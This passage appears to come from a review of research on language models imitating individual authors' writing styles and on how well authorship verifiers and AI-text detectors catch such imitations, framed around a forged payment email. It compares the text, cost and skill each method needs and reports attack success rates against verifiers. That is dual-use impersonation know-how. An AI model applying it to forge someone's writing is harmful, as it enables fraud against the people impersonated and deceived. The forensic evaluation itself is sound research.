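One way to avoid circular scoring is to judge the output with a different measure from the one that steered it. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Learning to Generate Text in Arbitrary Writing Styles* for STYLEMC, which steers text toward an individual author using 16 short Reddit comments.

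STYLEMC first drafts a text and then revises it. The drafting step extends FUDGE from a yes-or-no attribute to an authorship embedding. A network with 82 million parameters predicts the finished text's embedding from its opening, and STYLEMC raises the probability of tokens that bring this prediction closer to the target author's embedding. To revise the draft, it blanks out a couple of tokens at a time and uses another language model to propose replacements. It scores each new version for fluency and for closeness to the author's embedding. It sometimes accepts a worse version to keep the search from getting stuck, and it returns the best version it found.

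Khan and colleagues tested the method on 800 authors from four Reddit forums and scored the results with two other embeddings. One was built the same way as the steering embedding, but from five million Reddit users instead of one million. A different team had trained the other on different data to make it respond less to topic.

| Text compared with the author's samples | Related embedding | Independent embedding |
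|---|---|---|
| Other comments by the same author | 0.852 | 0.864 |
| GPT-4 with the samples in its prompt | 0.767 | 0.637 |
| STYLEMC | 0.849 | 0.762 |

STYLEMC closed 96 per cent of the gap between GPT-4 and the real author when scored with the embedding related to its steering signal, but 55 per cent when scored with the independent embedding. The difference suggests how much that relation can raise a score, although the two embeddings also differ in other ways.

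Even the 55 per cent figure overstates STYLEMC's performance, because the GPT-4 version dated from June 2023 and its prompt contained only the first 32 tokens of each comment. STYLEMC's scores also came with a loss of fluency. Its texts differed from human comments by 322 per cent in perplexity, compared with 47 per cent for GPT-4. Having GPT-4 write the draft and STYLEMC revise it worked better, with an independent score of 0.736 and a perplexity difference of 40 per cent.

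A simpler experiment tested control over visible habits. Khan and colleagues took comments by 25 users and made one set of copies in lower case and another without punctuation. They then steered toward embeddings at various points between the originals and the altered copies. The closer the target was to the lower-case version, the fewer capitals the output contained, and the same held for punctuation. Capitals and punctuation marks can be counted directly, so no embedding is needed to judge the output. However, the experiment covers only two habits, both easy to copy.

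### Adding a vector to the model's internal states

STYLEMC changes the probabilities of tokens, while activation steering changes the internal states from which the model computes those probabilities. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of a few thousand numbers. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to these internal states while the model writes.

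In Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, the method is called StyleVector. For each text that a user has written, a chatbot writes a generic answer to the same request. The program runs both texts through the model and records the internal state at the end of each. The steering vector is the average difference,

v = average of (state after the user's text − state after the generic text),

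and during generation the program replaces each state h at one chosen layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Since both texts answer the same request, the subtraction is meant to cancel the content and leave the style.

The processing took 12 to 27 seconds per user, compared with one to two minutes for fine-tuning a small set of extra parameters. The vector took up 0.01 megabytes, compared with 17 for the extra parameters. When α was negative, the output was less like the user's real text than unsteered output was, so the vector carries some information about the user.

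It is hard to tell what kind of information StyleVector's vectors carry about a user. Zhang and colleagues scored its output by word overlap with what the user had written, for example with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Compared with unsteered Llama 2, ROUGE-L rose by 0.2 per cent for scientific abstracts and by 26 per cent for the titles of papers. Matching a user's favourite subjects raises this score as readily as matching the user's style. A vector that only made a wordy chatbot write shorter titles would also raise it.

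Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, argue that the subtraction does not remove the content, and that a steered model may imitate the topics in a user's history. When they reran StyleVector on Llama 3 with five past texts per user, the gain for paper titles shrank to 1.5 per cent, while the gain for news headlines grew from 3 per cent in the original study to 16 per cent. The rerun does not refute the original results, because it changed both the model and the amount of history, but it shows that those results transfer poorly between settings.

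The rerun also shows that word overlap can differ widely from other judgements. When Chen and colleagues put a user's past titles into the prompt, ROUGE-L fell from 0.388 to 0.138, but GPT-5 judged the resulting titles slightly more personal than those written without samples. Their own method, GLASS, splits the internal states into many narrow features before computing a vector, and it scored best on most measures. Its lead on ROUGE-L is partly circular, however, because GLASS uses ROUGE-L to choose the examples from which it builds some of its vectors.

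Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, doubted that a single vector can hold an author's whole style. In their method, A3S, the model rewrites a sample of the author's text to reverse one aspect of its style, such as making a funny tone serious. It produces four rewrites for each of four aspects: tone, narrative perspective, structure and figurative language. The differences between the sample and the rewrites give one vector per aspect. Because the vectors partly conflict, a plain average would cancel some of the signal, so A3S gives more weight to large values and to vectors that align with the others. For each new text, it raises the steering strength until the output breaks down, then lowers it.

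The model sometimes changed aspects other than the one requested. GPT-4.1 judged tone to be the most changed aspect in 94 per cent of the rewrites that targeted tone, but structure to be the most changed in 26 per cent of those that targeted structure. The structure vector still helped when combined with the others.

Tran and colleagues' main test was to rewrite one Reddit user's comment in another user's style. An ordinary prompt telling Llama to imitate the sample scored highest on LUAR, an authorship embedding, with 0.849 against 0.656 for A3S on the same model. But the prompted model had copied from the sample. Its output was 23 times as long as the comment it was supposed to rewrite, and its word overlap with the sample was 0.591, against 0.039 for A3S. Embedding scores don't distinguish copying from imitation, so they mean little without a check for copied text. A3S scored only slightly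 higher on LUAR than three more elaborate prompting methods, which first describe the author's style in words, but it had a clearer lead on the topic-resistant embedding that Khan and colleagues had used for independent evaluation.

On that second embedding, an older rewriting model named TinyStyler beat A3S by 0.788 to 0.678. TinyStyler had used the same embedding as its guide, and Tran and colleagues suspected that this favoured it. So they asked people which of two rewrites better matched the sample. A3S won 114 judgements and TinyStyler won 71, with 25 ties, the reverse of the embedding's ranking. But a rewrite can win such a comparison without resembling the author much.

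In one printed example, the input is "Verratti is practically untouchable", about a footballer, and the target author writes mostly in lower case with occasional bursts of capitals. A3S turned the sentence into "VerrATTI IS PRACtically UNTACHOOL!!!!!" The program exaggerated a real habit of the author until the text was barely readable.

### Predicting the adjustment from three abstracts

StyleVector and A3S compute a new vector for each author by running the language model over that author's texts. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained networks to predict the adjustment directly from the authorship embeddings of three abstracts by a scientist (*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*). One version predicts a steering vector for each layer. Another, a hypernetwork, predicts an adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters for the language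 model. Unlike a steering vector, which pushes every token in the same direction, an adapter has an effect that depends on what the model is writing.

The task was to write the abstract of another paper from an outline of its content. Popp and colleagues compared the two networks with a steering vector computed roughly as in StyleVector, with two kinds of prompt, and with a fine-tuned model that was given the three abstracts in its prompt. An author classifier then attributed each generated abstract to the author of the most similar abstracts in a collection covering all the authors. The table gives the share attributed to the intended author, first for 203 authors whose papers were used in training and then for 328 new authors. For the first group, the last column shows how often another language model chose the generated abstract over the real one.

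| Source of the abstract | Attributed to the author | Attributed, new authors | Preferred to the real abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without author information | 31.0% | 22.9% | 97.9% |
| Prompt with three abstracts | 28.1% | 18.3% | 91.5% |
| Computed steering vector | 34.5% | 26.2% | 94.3% |
| Predicted steering vector | 35.0% | 28.4% | 89.6% |
| Predicted adapter | 36.5% | 31.4% | 91.3% |
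| Fine-tuned model | 49.8% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| The real author | 53.2% | 41.5% | – |

The fine-tuned model came close to the real authors, but its abstracts often repeated themselves, and the judge mostly preferred the real ones. The adjustments that needed less computation preserved quality but brought the text only slightly closer to the authors. The predicted adapter beat a prompt without author information by 11 abstracts out of 203 in the first group and by 28 out of 328 for the new authors. Putting the three abstracts into the prompt worsened the results in both groups, possibly because the instruction to imitate pushed this small model toward a generic formal tone.

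Popp and colleagues also compared the computed vectors with the predicted ones. The two kinds scored almost the same but pointed in unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity between −0.03 and −0.05. A program therefore does not need to find one particular direction in the model to reach these scores.

### How much of the score is style

In the first row of the table, the model had no information about the author, yet the classifier still attributed 31.0 per cent of its abstracts to the right person. Random guessing among 203 authors would succeed 0.5 per cent of the time. Although the model was not imitating anyone, a study that compared this result only with chance would report that it imitates authors 62 times better than chance.

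Content explains this result. Scientists tend to stay with their subjects, so an abstract about a given paper resembles its author's other abstracts no matter who writes it. Popp and colleagues checked this by varying content and style separately. With the content held fixed, replacing the real abstract with a style-neutral one lowered the score from 53.2 to 31.0 per cent. This 22.2-point drop is not due to style alone, because a real abstract can also contain details that the outline left out.

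Popp and colleagues then had the fine-tuned model write abstracts of other people's papers in the target authors' styles. The model had scored 49.8 per cent on the target authors' own papers. The classifier attributed only 0.3 per cent of the new abstracts to the target author, no better than guessing. Without any author information, the figure was 0.0 per cent.

The classifier may be unable to recognise an author on an unfamiliar subject, or the model may be unable to carry a style from one subject to another. The experiment cannot show which of these caused the result. It would be useful to test the classifier on real abstracts by authors who had changed fields. If it recognised those, the cause would be the model's failure to carry the style over.

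The scores in the table cannot measure how well a model imitates an author, and Popp and colleagues use them only to rank methods. Content alone can reach a score of 31.0, and real abstracts reach 53.2. The predicted adapter covers about a quarter of the distance between the two. Even that gain may not come from imitating the particular author, because a vector or adapter might make any abstract look more like human work, which would bring it closer to all the human authors at once. Ruling this out would require steering with the wrong author's vector and checking whether the score rises just as much, a control that Popp and colleagues acknowledge they did not run.

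The same doubt applies to TRACE, where Thor's classifier can score a text higher for containing Norse names, and to StyleVector, where word overlap is higher when a text covers the user's usual subjects. It applies less to tests in which the content comes from someone else. Khan and colleagues had STYLEMC rewrite comments from one Reddit forum in the style of users from another, in 2,880 pairings. Similarity to the target user, measured with the independent embedding, rose from 0.435 to 0.618, while the meaning stayed almost the same (0.968 similarity to the original). So a program can bring a text closer to an author's style without taking on the author's subject.

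A text can move toward an author and still be closer to many of the other 202, so this result is consistent with the 0.3 per cent. In the rewriting test, the ranking again depended on the measure used. STYLEMC scored higher than GPT-4 on the related embedding (0.768 to 0.738), but GPT-4 scored higher on the independent one (0.723 to 0.618), though GPT-4 changed the meaning more.

### Controlled generation on equal terms

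Circular scores and weak baselines are common in research on controlled text generation, the wider field that includes TRACE. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, point to three papers on controlling sentiment. Each used different test prompts and a different classifier to score the output, so nobody can tell from the published figures which method works best.

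Lorandi and Belz tested 12 systems, including GeDi, DExperts and two large language models controlled by prompting. They gave every system the same test prompts and cleaned up all the outputs with the same program. To judge whether a text had the wanted sentiment or topic, they averaged the results of three classifiers, so that no system could come out ahead by suiting just one of them. Most systems did worse than their developers had reported, often substantially.

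The literature search used to select systems found 44 papers on controlling sentiment, topic or the inclusion of given words, but only 10 came with public code and a trained model. The results of the other 34 are hard for outsiders to check.

The study did not cover TRACE, activation steering or any attempt at a persona. Its search took place in September 2023, before most of these methods existed. But sentiment is an easier target than a voice. People largely agree on whether a review is positive, and many independent classifiers can test for it. If published results for sentiment turn out smaller when re-examined, the results for characters and authors, which rest on weaker measures, probably deserve more skepticism.

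### What each method costs

The resources needed for cheap steering are better established than the quality of the results. In *TINY_SCHILLER*, a small German experiment, Schutera (2026) prepared eleven plays by Friedrich Schiller as training data and fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters to speak as Karl Moor, the robber captain of *Die Räuber*. The model first learned from the dialogue of all eleven plays, which took 3 hours and 34 minutes. Fine-tuning it to speak as Moor then took three minutes on a consumer graphics card and used 127 examples. The longer stage is necessary only once, because copies of the resulting model can be fine-tuned for other characters.

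Schutera makes no claim about the quality of the output. The fine-tuned model predicted 98.9 per cent of tokens correctly, but on only three held-out examples. The examples came from overlapping stretches of dialogue, so the model had probably seen much of the held-out text in training. In the printed sample, the model responds to the prompt "Freiheit?" ("Freedom?") with the fragment "Frein!" and soon generates lines for another character as well.

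The table compares the methods with plain prompting. None of the studies measured how much skill a user needs, so the last column is an estimate based on the steps involved.

| Method | Text from the target | One-time preparation | Work per target | Cost while writing | Skill and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | None, or a few samples | None | Writing a prompt | Up to about 3 times normal with long samples | Ordinary chatbot use |
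| TRACE | About 300 answers | About 20 GPU hours per language model | 3 seconds | 1.1 times normal | Programming; token probabilities |
| STYLEMC | 16 short comments | Training a predictor on one GPU | Computing an embedding | Many trial edits per text | Programming; several open models |
| StyleVector | The user's past texts | Choosing layer and strength | 12 to 27 seconds | Close to normal | Programming; an open model |
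| A3S | One sample, or several posts joined together | Choosing layers | 28 to 33 seconds | About 7 generations per text | Programming; an open model |
| Predicted vector or adapter | 3 abstracts | Training a network on 826 abstracts | One run of the network | Close to normal | Machine-learning experience; an open model |
| Character fine-tuning | 127 examples | 3 hours 34 minutes | 3 minutes | Normal | Running a supplied script; a 12-gigabyte graphics card |

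The figures come from different models and machines, so only large differences between rows are informative. The largest are in preparation time. Weng and colleagues spent about 20 hours preparing the language model, then under four minutes fitting weights for all 76 characters. This suits a games company with many characters. For someone who wants to imitate one manager, the preparation takes up nearly all the time needed, unless someone else has already prepared the same model and shared the result.

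The seconds a method takes per author can also understate how much computing it uses. To produce its first text for a new author, A3S processed about 348,000 tokens and generated 57,000. The three more elaborate prompting methods processed between 2,800 and 8,100 tokens and generated between 900 and 2,200. Later texts in the same voice require far less computing from A3S because the program can store the vector.

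Whom a method can imitate depends on how much text it needs. A person who has broken into a manager's mailbox may find 300 emails by the manager, while someone who has only corresponded with the manager may have three. Three emails are enough for the predicted vectors and adapters or for a prompt.

Plain prompting needs the least preparation and skill. It did poorly in several of these tests, but that may not hold for current chatbots. The steered models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the prompted models they were compared with were the same small models. The strongest prompted model in the author tests was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which already outperformed STYLEMC on one of the two embeddings in the rewriting test.

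## Tests against authorship verification

An average similarity score can show that one method imitates an author better than another, but not how many imitations an authorship verification program would accept. The first experiments on that question used human imitators, and their results give a baseline for judging language models.

### Amateurs imitating a novelist

For *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt paid 45 people a few dollars each to imitate the novelist Cormac McCarthy. The participants were not professional writers and knew nothing about stylometry. They read a 2,500-word extract from *The Road* and then described their own day in about 500 words, in the third person. They also wrote a second essay in which they tried to hide their own style. The whole task, including both essays, took about an hour. Each participant also supplied at least 6,500 words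 of earlier essays or reports.

The programs in this experiment performed attribution, which means choosing the most likely author from a list of candidates. Brennan and colleagues drew 1,000 random lists of participants at each of several sizes, from 5 to 40 people. When they tested the imitations, they added McCarthy as a candidate. Up to 67 per cent of the imitations led the program to choose McCarthy, depending on which of three programs they used. One program, which measured 557 features, including the rates of 403 function words, made this mistake about half as often as the other two.

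Attribution is easier to beat than verification because the program has to pick one of the candidates. Suppose an imitation is at a distance of 0.40 from McCarthy's writing and at least 0.50 from everyone else's. An attribution program will name McCarthy, while a verifier with a threshold of 0.265 will reject the text. McCarthy was also the only novelist on the list. The other candidates' samples were essays and reports, so any third-person story about someone's day might have resembled his writing more than theirs. Measuring this effect would have required a group who wrote the same kind of story without imitating anyone.

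When participants in Brennan and colleagues' study tried to hide their style, the programs did little better than random guessing. Wang, Juola and Riddell (*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, 2026) repeated the study with new participants and concluded that the original had probably overstated this effect. The original study compared the disguised essays with the participants' earlier writing. Each person's earlier essays often covered similar subjects, which made them easy to match with each other, but the disguised essays were all about the writer's neighbourhood.

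Wang, Juola and Riddell therefore added a control group, who described their neighbourhoods without any instruction about style. With ten candidates, guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. The program identified 36.6 per cent of the control group's authors, 21.5 per cent of those who imitated McCarthy and 14.0 per cent of those who simply tried to write differently. Translating the control essays into Japanese and back by machine lowered the control group's rate to 23.6 per cent. Each group had only 17 to 27 people, and the study did not measure how often the imitations passed as McCarthy's work. It confirms that an untrained person can hide from stylometry to some extent, which is easier than passing as someone else.

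### The likelihood ratio

Forensic linguists prefer to report the strength of the evidence instead of a yes or no. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio,

LR = p(score | same author) / p(score | different authors),

where the score is a verifier's measure of how alike the questioned and known texts are. Suppose the clerk's email gets a certain score. In trials on emails of known authorship, a score like this turns up in 8 of every 100 comparisons between texts by the same author and in 2 of every 100 between texts by different authors. The likelihood ratio is then 4. Analysts often take its logarithm, which is positive when the evidence favours the same author, negative when it favours different authors and zero when it favours neither. Calibration is the step that converts a verifier's raw scores into these ratios, using texts whose authors are known.

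By Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio multiplies the odds based on the other evidence, so a ratio of 4 can still leave the manager unlikely to have written the email. If a new bank account and an odd sending time had already made the odds 9 to 1 against the manager, a ratio of 4 would change them to 9 to 4 against, a probability of about 31 per cent that the manager wrote it. The linguist can therefore report the ratio and leave the rest of the evidence to the court.

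The lower half of the fraction is ordinarily based on other people writing in their own way, but the suspect in the clerk's case is imitating the manager. If 6 in every 100 imitations got the same score as the email, the ratio of manager to imitator would be 8 to 6, or about 1.3, which is very weak evidence. A verifier calibrated on ordinary writers could therefore make a good forgery look like strong evidence that the manager wrote it. The size of this risk depends on how imitations score.

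### How n-gram tracing and LambdaG work

N-gram tracing looks for short sequences that two texts have in common. In the version that Zeng and Nini used, the sequences are runs of nine characters. If A is the set of different runs in the questioned text and B is the set in the known texts, the similarity is the Simpson coefficient,

S = (number of runs in both A and B) / (number of runs in the smaller set).

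For example, "as soon as you can" contains ten runs of nine characters and "as soon as you like" contains eleven. They share seven, all from the words "as soon as you", so the coefficient is 7/10, or 0.7. Dividing by the smaller set keeps a short email from scoring lower just because the manager's known emails are much longer. A run of nine characters often spans two or three words, so the method picks up a writer's habitual phrases.

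Character runs can also reflect the topic of a text. *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "f th", which occurs in both "of the" and "grief therapy". Zeng and Nini reduced this problem by masking the texts with part-of-speech labels before counting.

LambdaG, the method that Nini and colleagues developed, always works on masked texts. It builds a grammar model from the known author's writing. This is a very simple language model that predicts each function word, punctuation mark or label from the few items before it. LambdaG builds further grammar models from texts by a reference population, such as other people who write business emails. The score adds up, over every item t in the questioned text,

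log [ p(t | the author's grammar) / p(t | the population's grammar) ].

Suppose the manager puts a comma after a noun 30 per cent of the time and other people do so 10 per cent of the time. A comma in that position adds log 3, or 1.10, to the score. If the next word is "as", which follows a comma 5 per cent of the time in the manager's emails and 10 per cent of the time in other people's, the score falls by 0.69. Together the two items add 0.41, so they are 1.5 times as probable under the manager's grammar as under other people's. An analyst can show a court which phrases raised the score and which lowered it, which is not possible with an authorship embedding.

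In trials on twelve collections of texts, LambdaG outperformed seven other methods, including some neural networks. Small changes in the reference population had little effect on its performance. The impostors method, another established technique, is more sensitive to the choice of comparison texts. It repeatedly checks whether the questioned text is closer to the known author's writing than to texts by other people, using a random selection of features each time. Nini and colleagues cite a test on chat logs in which this method was right 92 per cent of the time when the comparison texts were also chat logs, but only 54 per cent of the time, close to chance, when they were business emails or academic articles.

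### GPT-4o against six verifiers

Zeng and Nini tested n-gram tracing, LambdaG and a version of the impostors method, along with the neural verifiers LUAR, STAR and AdHominem. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that anyone could use at low cost, to imitate authors from three collections. These were emails by employees of the energy company Enron (76 authors), text messages and online chats (46 authors), and tweets by people in Britain (60 authors).

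For each collection, Zeng and Nini chose one text by someone who was not a target author. They gave GPT-4o samples of each target author's writing and had it rewrite the text in that author's style. Because the source text stayed the same, differences in content could not explain differences in the scores. The simplest of the four prompting methods was a one-sentence instruction. In another, the model first wrote its own instructions, and in a third it was told to act as a specialist in mimicry and given a list of features to watch. The fourth and most elaborate method used plans, drafts and votes.

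All the verifiers mostly favoured different authors for the imitations and the genuine texts, whichever prompt GPT-4o had received. STAR rejected the imitations most firmly, while AdHominem's average scores were close to zero, so it often gave no useful answer. Imitated tweets were the easiest to reject and imitated emails the hardest. None of the elaborate prompts consistently outperformed the single-sentence prompt.

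Zeng and Nini also compared the imitations with genuine texts by other people. LambdaG and the impostors method rejected the imitations slightly less often than the genuine texts, as expected if imitation works a little. LUAR and STAR rejected the imitations more often in all three collections. On the Enron emails, the rejection rate was higher for imitations than for genuine emails by other people, by 69 per cent with LUAR and 40 per cent with n-gram tracing.

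These increases also mean that the two verifiers did badly on the genuine emails. A rejection rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so if LUAR's rate rose by 69 per cent, it started no higher than 59 per cent. LUAR must therefore have accepted at least four in ten emails by other people as the target's own. By the same calculation, n-gram tracing accepted at least 29 per cent. With either verifier, a colleague writing normally would have been more likely to pass as the manager than GPT-4o was when imitating the manager, so a good record against machine imitations is not evidence that a verifier can catch a human impostor.

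### Why the machine's text stood out

Zeng and Nini suggest that GPT-4o's vocabulary was too varied. They cut the texts to equal length and compared the imitations with the target authors' writing in three ways:

- The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The invoice, the supplier and the bank" has five different words out of seven, a ratio of 0.71.
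- Entropy measures how hard it is to predict which word will occur, given how often each word appears in the text. A writer who relies on a few favourite words has low entropy.
- Compressed size is the number of bytes that remain after a compression program has shortened the text. Repetitive text compresses to a smaller size.

GPT-4o's imitations scored higher than the real authors on all three measures in every collection. People reuse phrases out of habit, and n-gram tracing depends on that repetition. If the manager writes "as soon as you can" in every other email and the model words it differently each time, the imitation will share fewer n-grams with the known emails than a genuine email would.

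This explanation is plausible but incomplete. N-gram tracing was applied only to masked texts, in which "pay the invoice" and "settle the bill" are identical. A wide choice of nouns and verbs could not have affected it, so any effect must have come from the function words and the order of the word classes. The source texts may also have contributed. Every imitation in a collection was a rewrite of the same text, so if that text had a rich vocabulary, all the imitations would have kept some of it. Repeating the experiment with many source texts would show whether this happened.

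Zeng and Nini also suggest that LUAR and STAR, which were given the unmasked words, may have been detecting machine-written text, though their developers did not intend this. The networks may have rejected the imitations as much for sounding like a machine as for not sounding like the target. If so, they would probably also reject genuine emails that the manager had drafted with a chatbot's help. The experiment could not reveal this error because the Enron emails predate such tools.

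### Six newer models and the problem of copying

Gupta and Ishihara tested six models that were current in December 2025 and January 2026. Each model wrote four reviews in the style of each of 100 Amazon reviewers, for a total of 2,400. Two of the four reviews used the simple prompt, and two used a more detailed one that described what to imitate and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. A review passed if its LUAR distance from the reviewer's samples was below 0.265, which is a plain threshold rather than a calibrated likelihood ratio.

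The table gives the share of reviews that passed, followed by the number of sentences that exactly matched a sentence in the author's samples.

| Model | Passed, simple prompt | Passed, detailed prompt | Passed, overall | Exact matches, simple prompt | Exact matches, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.0% | 36.0% | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
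| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34 | 47 |

Gemini 3 Pro passed about a third of the time, but it also copied heavily, even when instructed not to. Some of its sentences were the reviewer's own with only the product changed. People also repeat themselves, so Gupta and Ishihara compared three of each reviewer's reviews with the other three and found 58 exact matches. Each of Gemini's totals covers two new reviews per reviewer, while this baseline used one comparison per reviewer, so Gemini's totals should be halved for a fair comparison. Even then, Gemini repeated the reviewers' sentences about six times as often as the reviewers repeated themselves.

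Copying probably explains much of Gemini's success. Gemini tended to come closer on LUAR to the authors whose samples shared more words with its reviews (the rank correlation was 0.41). But a small amount of copying was not enough to pass, since DeepSeek 3.2 copied more sentences than Claude Opus 4.5 and never passed. A defender who holds the same samples can find copied sentences with an ordinary text search. The clerk could search the manager's old emails this way, but would miss sentences copied from emails the clerk never received.

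The other five models had the opposite fault, mostly reusing the authors' phrases less than the authors did. This agrees with Zeng and Nini's finding that GPT-4o repeated too little. The instruction against copying explains part of the shortfall, but GPT 5.2 produced only two exact matches under the simple prompt, which contained no such instruction.

Gupta and Ishihara also trained classifiers to tell the six models and human reviewers apart. The classifiers identified the right source about 87 per cent of the time, and more than 95 per cent of the time for human reviews. Each model evidently kept a recognisable style while imitating someone else, but some of that style may be typographical. Several contractions, such as "don't" and "it's", appear more than once in the list of the most useful words, probably because the classifier treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters.

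The choice of reviewers affects how far the success rates apply to other people. Out of 2,144 authors, Gupta and Ishihara selected the 100 whose own reviews were most alike. For five of the six models, imitation worked better the more consistent an author's samples were, while an unusual style was neither easier nor harder to copy. Typical reviewers would therefore probably have been harder to imitate. However, a separate threshold for each selected author would have let through fewer of the reviews Gemini wrote under the simple prompt. Those reviews were on average 0.305 from the author's, while two reviews by the same author were on average 0.131 apart in this group, compared with 0.197 for reviewers in general.

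### Emails, news, forums and blogs

Prompted imitations do much better in *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025), at least for some kinds of text. The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, on 400 ordinary authors of news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blogs. Each model received five samples of an author's writing and a summary of another text by the same author, and wrote its own version from the summary. Two neural verifiers trained for the study then compared this version with the original. On pairs of human texts, these verifiers were right 88 to 91 per cent of the time.

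The table shows how often they attributed the machine's version and the original to the same author. Each range runs from the least to the most successful model. Four of the six models also worked from the summary alone, without samples.

| Kind of text | With five samples | With the summary only |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
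| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

Shared content accounts for much of the result, as it did with the scientific abstracts that Popp and colleagues tested. The models' emails passed about 85 per cent of the time even without samples to imitate. Adding samples raised the pass rate by about 11 percentage points for emails and by 2 to 4 points for news. These increases are a better guide to the effect of imitation than the total pass rates.

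The same problem helps explain why Wang and colleagues and Zeng and Nini got such different results with emails from the same company. Zeng and Nini's imitations carried the content of somebody else's email, so shared content could not make them look more like the target's writing. Three of their verifiers also worked on masked text. The clerk's case is probably closer to Zeng and Nini's test, because a fraudulent payment request is seldom a rewrite of an email the manager has already sent. But a forger who had read the manager's correspondence about a real invoice could still gain something from the shared subject.

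Shared content explains only part of the table, because the blog imitations also had the same content as the originals and about four in five of them failed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the informality and variety of blogs, whereas news articles and business emails follow conventions that a model has already learned. A second test suggests that the email samples did give the models some information about individual authors. Wang and colleagues trained attribution programs on the emails of 150 people and checked whether the programs ranked the target among the five most likely authors of each imitation. For the four models tested both with and without samples, the programs did so for 56 to 62 per cent of the emails written with samples and 27 to 29 per cent of those written without. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference, so a forger with a large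 archive of emails would gain little by adding more of them to the prompt.

### Attacks designed to defeat a verifier

All of these language models worked from prompts, and none received a verifier's scores while writing. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) used language models for more determined attacks on one accurate verification model. The attacks had to change a text's apparent author while preserving its meaning. The highest success rates were 78 per cent for impersonation and 92 per cent for obfuscation.

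Obfuscation was easier than impersonation, plausibly because a text can stop resembling its author by changing in almost any direction, while an impersonation has to match the habits of one particular person. The experiments with human writers are consistent with this, since many participants could hide from an attribution program with no training and no example to follow.

The 78 per cent figure is compatible with Zeng and Nini's results because it is a maximum, from the most successful attack on one verifier, while they reported averages over all their imitations and six verifiers. They also deliberately used a low-effort imitator. The two studies suggest that verification works well against someone who only asks a chatbot for an imitation, but can fail badly against someone who sets out to beat a known system. An office that relied on verification would therefore be wise to keep its choice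 of verifier private and to use more than one kind.

The success rates for prompting will also go out of date quickly. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and all six models that Gupta and Ishihara tested. The rate ranged from zero to 32.5 per cent among those six, even though they were all on the market in the same two months. Gupta and Ishihara describe their results as a snapshot and recommend repeating such tests regularly.

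The evidence from prompting does not carry over to classifier-guided decoding. If prompted imitations fail because they repeat the target's stock phrases too rarely, a method that changes the probability of every token might partly correct this. But LambdaG scores function words in their order, and TRACE's word weights contain no information about order. The nearest results are STYLEMC's average embedding scores, which do not show how many of its texts a forensic verifier would have accepted. A direct test would run n-gram tracing and LambdaG on steered texts, prompted texts from the same model, and genuine texts by other people.

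## Tests against AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector doesn't need samples of the manager's writing to judge whether a machine wrote the clerk's email, as an authorship verifier would. In 2023 two groups, both mainly at the University of Maryland, published opposing mathematical arguments about how well any detector could ever do this.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that holds for all detectors, including ones that nobody has built yet. It connects two quantities:

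- The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Pure guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.
- The total variation distance (TV) measures how much two sources of text differ. Each source gives every possible text some probability, and TV is half the sum of the differences between these probabilities. It is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

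The limit is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.2, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even the best possible detector would rank a machine text above a human text only about two times in three.

TV is also the largest possible gap between the two sources' chances of producing a text of any particular kind, including the kind that a given detector flags. The share of machine texts that a detector catches can therefore exceed the share of human texts that it wrongly flags by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2, a detector that flags 1 per cent of human texts can catch at most 21 per cent of machine texts. The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged. Calculating this area for a detector that reaches the limit at every point gives the formula.

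Sadasivan and colleagues note that the theorem also covers imitation. The human source can be a single person, and the machine source can be a model that an adversary has trained to write like that person.

How much the limit on detectors matters depends on the total variation distance between human and machine text, which is extremely hard to measure because there are so many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues expected better language models to reduce it. As evidence, they divided GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group's label, and compared short sequences of labels. By this measure, larger versions of GPT-2 were closer to human web text. But merging tokens into groups can only hide differences between two sources, so the true distances could have been much larger than these estimates and need not have followed the same trend.

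### Longer texts and more messages

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the formula but objected that a defender often has more than one text, and small differences add up across texts. Suppose 60 per cent of machine-written emails and 40 per cent of the manager's own emails contain the word "just", and the two kinds are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.2, and someone who guesses from a single email will be right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who has 25 emails from one source, and checks whether more than half contain the word, will be right 85 per cent of the time. With 100 emails the figure is about 97 per cent.

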